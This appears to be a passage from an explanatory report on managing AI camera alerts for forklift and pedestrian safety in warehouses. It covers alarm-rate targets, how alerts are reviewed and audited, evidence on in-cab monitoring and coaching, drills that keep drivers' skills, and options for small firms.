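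Under the international standard, an alarm tells an operator about a malfunction or abnormal condition that needs a timely response. A message that a valve has closed as planned is not an alarm. Engineers go through a plant's alarms one by one, a process called rationalisation, and record why each exists, how urgent it is and what the operator should do. Operators may "shelve" a nuisance alarm only for a limited time, after which the system brings it back.

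The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises the targets. During steady running, each operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than two is poor. The reason is that an operator takes about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading recover. During an upset, there should be no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes. (These figures predate the latest edition of EEMUA 191, so anyone designing a system should check that edition.)

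The target is a sensible check on the warehouse reviewer's workload. A single reviewer would receive 4.4 alerts every ten minutes, more than double the level that counts as poor. At the lower false-alarm rate, the reviewer would receive 0.6, which is within the target.

For drivers, the same target is misleading. If ten drivers share the alerts equally, each hears about 21 a shift, or 0.4 every ten minutes. The system easily meets the target, even though 20 of those 21 alerts are false and the driver has two seconds to respond instead of ten minutes. Another target limits the ten most frequent alarms to a few per cent of the total. That makes sense in a refinery with thousands of alarms, but a warehouse with a dozen cameras could never meet it. The IChemE Safety Centre itself says the benchmarks are for process plants with centralised control rooms, and that other industries need to calibrate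 them.

The method applies to warehouses better than the numbers do. A warehouse can write down a response for each alert, fix the worst camera first, and replay last month's alerts to see what a new setting would have done. It can also borrow the idea of a "highly managed alarm". According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, alarms that hazardous sites rely on to prevent major accidents need more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than other alarms. HSE wrote this for sites such as refineries, but a warehouse manager could give the same extra attention to the one crossing without a barrier.

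### Checking the reviewer and the cameras

A random audit of closed alerts is a poor way to find serious mistakes. Suppose the reviewer wrongly dismisses one real alert in ten, which is about one a shift, along with some 200 correctly dismissed false alarms. An auditor who rechecks 20 dismissed alerts from that shift has less than a one in ten chance of finding the mistake. The audit is still useful for noticing careless work, such as a reviewer closing 30-second clips after four seconds.

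An employer can check whether a reviewer is missing dangers by having a safety adviser slip a few old clips of known dangers into the reviewer's list every week. The reviewer should know about these tests, and the manager should treat a miss first as a sign of too many alerts.

The dummy does the same job for the cameras. A single batch of 20 passes is too small to reveal a fall in detection from 95% to 90%, but the employer can combine results over time. If a supervisor sends the dummy through five times each working day, there will be 150 passes after six weeks. A system that still detects 95% should miss about seven or eight of them. An employer that investigates when misses reach 13 would catch a fall to 90% about three times in four, and would rarely investigate when detection hadn't fallen.

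Directors need these results in a form they can question, because a figure showing that 100% of alerts were closed means very little on its own. A monthly report could give the number of alerts, the share that proved real, the age of the oldest unread one, the hours each camera was out of action, and how many planted clips and dummies went undetected. It should also list changed settings and who approved them.

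The Institute for Work & Health recommends shared responsibility for AI, for instance through an oversight committee. A committee is well suited to debating thresholds and reviewing test results, especially if drivers and pedestrians sit on it. Sending alerts to a committee is a bad idea, because if six people share the job of responding to a blocked camera, each may assume that another has done it.

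### Which of these measures researchers have tested

The best evidence is for following up on alerts. In *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (2016), Bell, Taylor and colleagues studied 315 vehicles at 20 sites belonging to a haulage company and an oil and gas services company. In one period, a light in the cab flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. In another, supervisors also watched clips with the drivers and coached them. A control group got neither the lights nor the coaching.

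The lights alone made no significant difference compared with the control group. With coaching added, the odds of risky driving fell by 48% relative to the control group, and drivers were still doing better after the feedback ended. In the Australian truck study, though, an alarm in the cab worked fairly well even without follow-up. The alerts were quite different, since a vibrating seat can wake a driver, while a silent light only flags a manoeuvre that has already happened.

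The study randomised the sites at only one of the two companies, the system's supplier scored the clips, and the main outcome was risky driving rather than crashes. It also shows that planned follow-up doesn't always happen. Supervisors were meant to coach every driver who had a serious clip that week. Over the whole coaching period, 88% of those drivers had at least one recorded session, but at one site only 52% did. Truck Drivers US's *How Effective Are In-Cab Monitoring and Coaching Systems?* reports a Virginia Tech study in which coaching worked better when it took place within a week of the event, which gives some support for setting a deadline for coaching.

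There is almost no evidence on whether AI safety tools reduce injuries. Jetha, Bakhtari and colleagues (2025), in *Do occupational health and safety tools that utilize artificial intelligence*, searched for studies from 2018 onwards that measured whether the tools reduced injury or illness. They found 1,255 articles, of which two qualified and only one was good enough to use. That study tested a chatbot that sent stretching exercises to engineers and clerical workers in Japan who had stiff necks and sore backs.

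The evidence for cleaning up alarms comes mostly from accident inquiries and engineers' experience. ABB describes a gas plant in Egypt where the alarm rate fell from 400 to 8 every ten minutes and shutdowns fell from 25 to 6 a year, but ABB led that work, sells the service and offers no comparison plant. The case for named responders, recorded overrides, contract terms, planted clips and reports to directors also rests on expert judgement. Most of these measures cost little, and the accidents at Buncefield and elsewhere show what can happen without them, so an employer has good reason to adopt them before anyone runs a trial. Hiring three reviewers is expensive, so the employer should first check whether a barrier would do more.

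### Keeping skills

Workers may lose the ability to manage without the system. In *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* (2026), an opinion article in Occupational Health & Safety, the safety consultant Shawn Galloway argues that investing in AI to prevent accidents may erode people's capacity to recover when something goes wrong. There is little research behind this concern. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, 2026), a review with several NIOSH authors, found 35 sources on AI and the deterioration of skills, nine of which were primary research. Bainbridge's older argument about control rooms is still a good reason to take the problem seriously.

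Practice is the obvious remedy. Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors*, guidance from the offshore industry, recommends that people who use alarm systems practise with rare and unusual scenarios. In the warehouse, drivers could work an hour each week with the buzzer off. The automatic brakes would stay on, the speed limit would drop to walking pace and a spotter would stand at the crossing.

Drivers will look around more carefully during a drill because they know about it, so the drill keeps up the habit but doesn't measure it. A supervisor can measure it by using footage from ordinary work to check what share of the time drivers slow down at a blind corner when the buzzer is silent. If that share falls month after month, the drivers are relying on the cameras instead of looking for themselves.

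A second drill tests how the organisation responds when a camera stops working. With a spotter already in place, the safety adviser covers a camera without warning and times how long someone takes to notice and stop the trucks. To check the software's recommendations, the adviser can list the site's five most dangerous places before opening the software's ranking, and then look into the differences.

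These drills also make it possible to switch the system off. The Institute for Work & Health advises employers to train workers for whatever replaces a retired system, including a manual procedure. An employer may need that procedure at an hour's notice if an update goes wrong, and a manager who can't run a warehouse safely without its cameras will be tempted to keep using faulty ones.

### Firms that cannot staff a review

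A small firm usually has fewer alerts as well as fewer people. With one forklift, 500 encounters a shift and the same error rates, it would get 10 or 11 alerts, which take about half an hour to review. Finding a second person to review them is harder. The owner may set the delivery targets, drive the forklift and then review the alerts about their own driving.

A firm with no staff to spare for reviewing alerts gains most from measures that need no reviewer, such as putting up a fixed barrier or unloading lorries before the other staff arrive. If it still needs cameras, it could install one at the most dangerous crossing instead of six around the building, and pay an outside reviewer to confirm the alerts, as the fatigue-camera supplier's observers did for the Australian trucks. It might also arrange with a neighbouring firm to review each other's alerts free of charge. In either case, somebody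 on site still has to answer when the outside reviewer calls.

Certification could help small firms most, since they are the least able to test software themselves. But according to the CDC's summary, the success of certification depends on strong customer demand or a government mandate. Until then, a firm that can't review its alerts should set its layout and speed limit as if it had no cameras.
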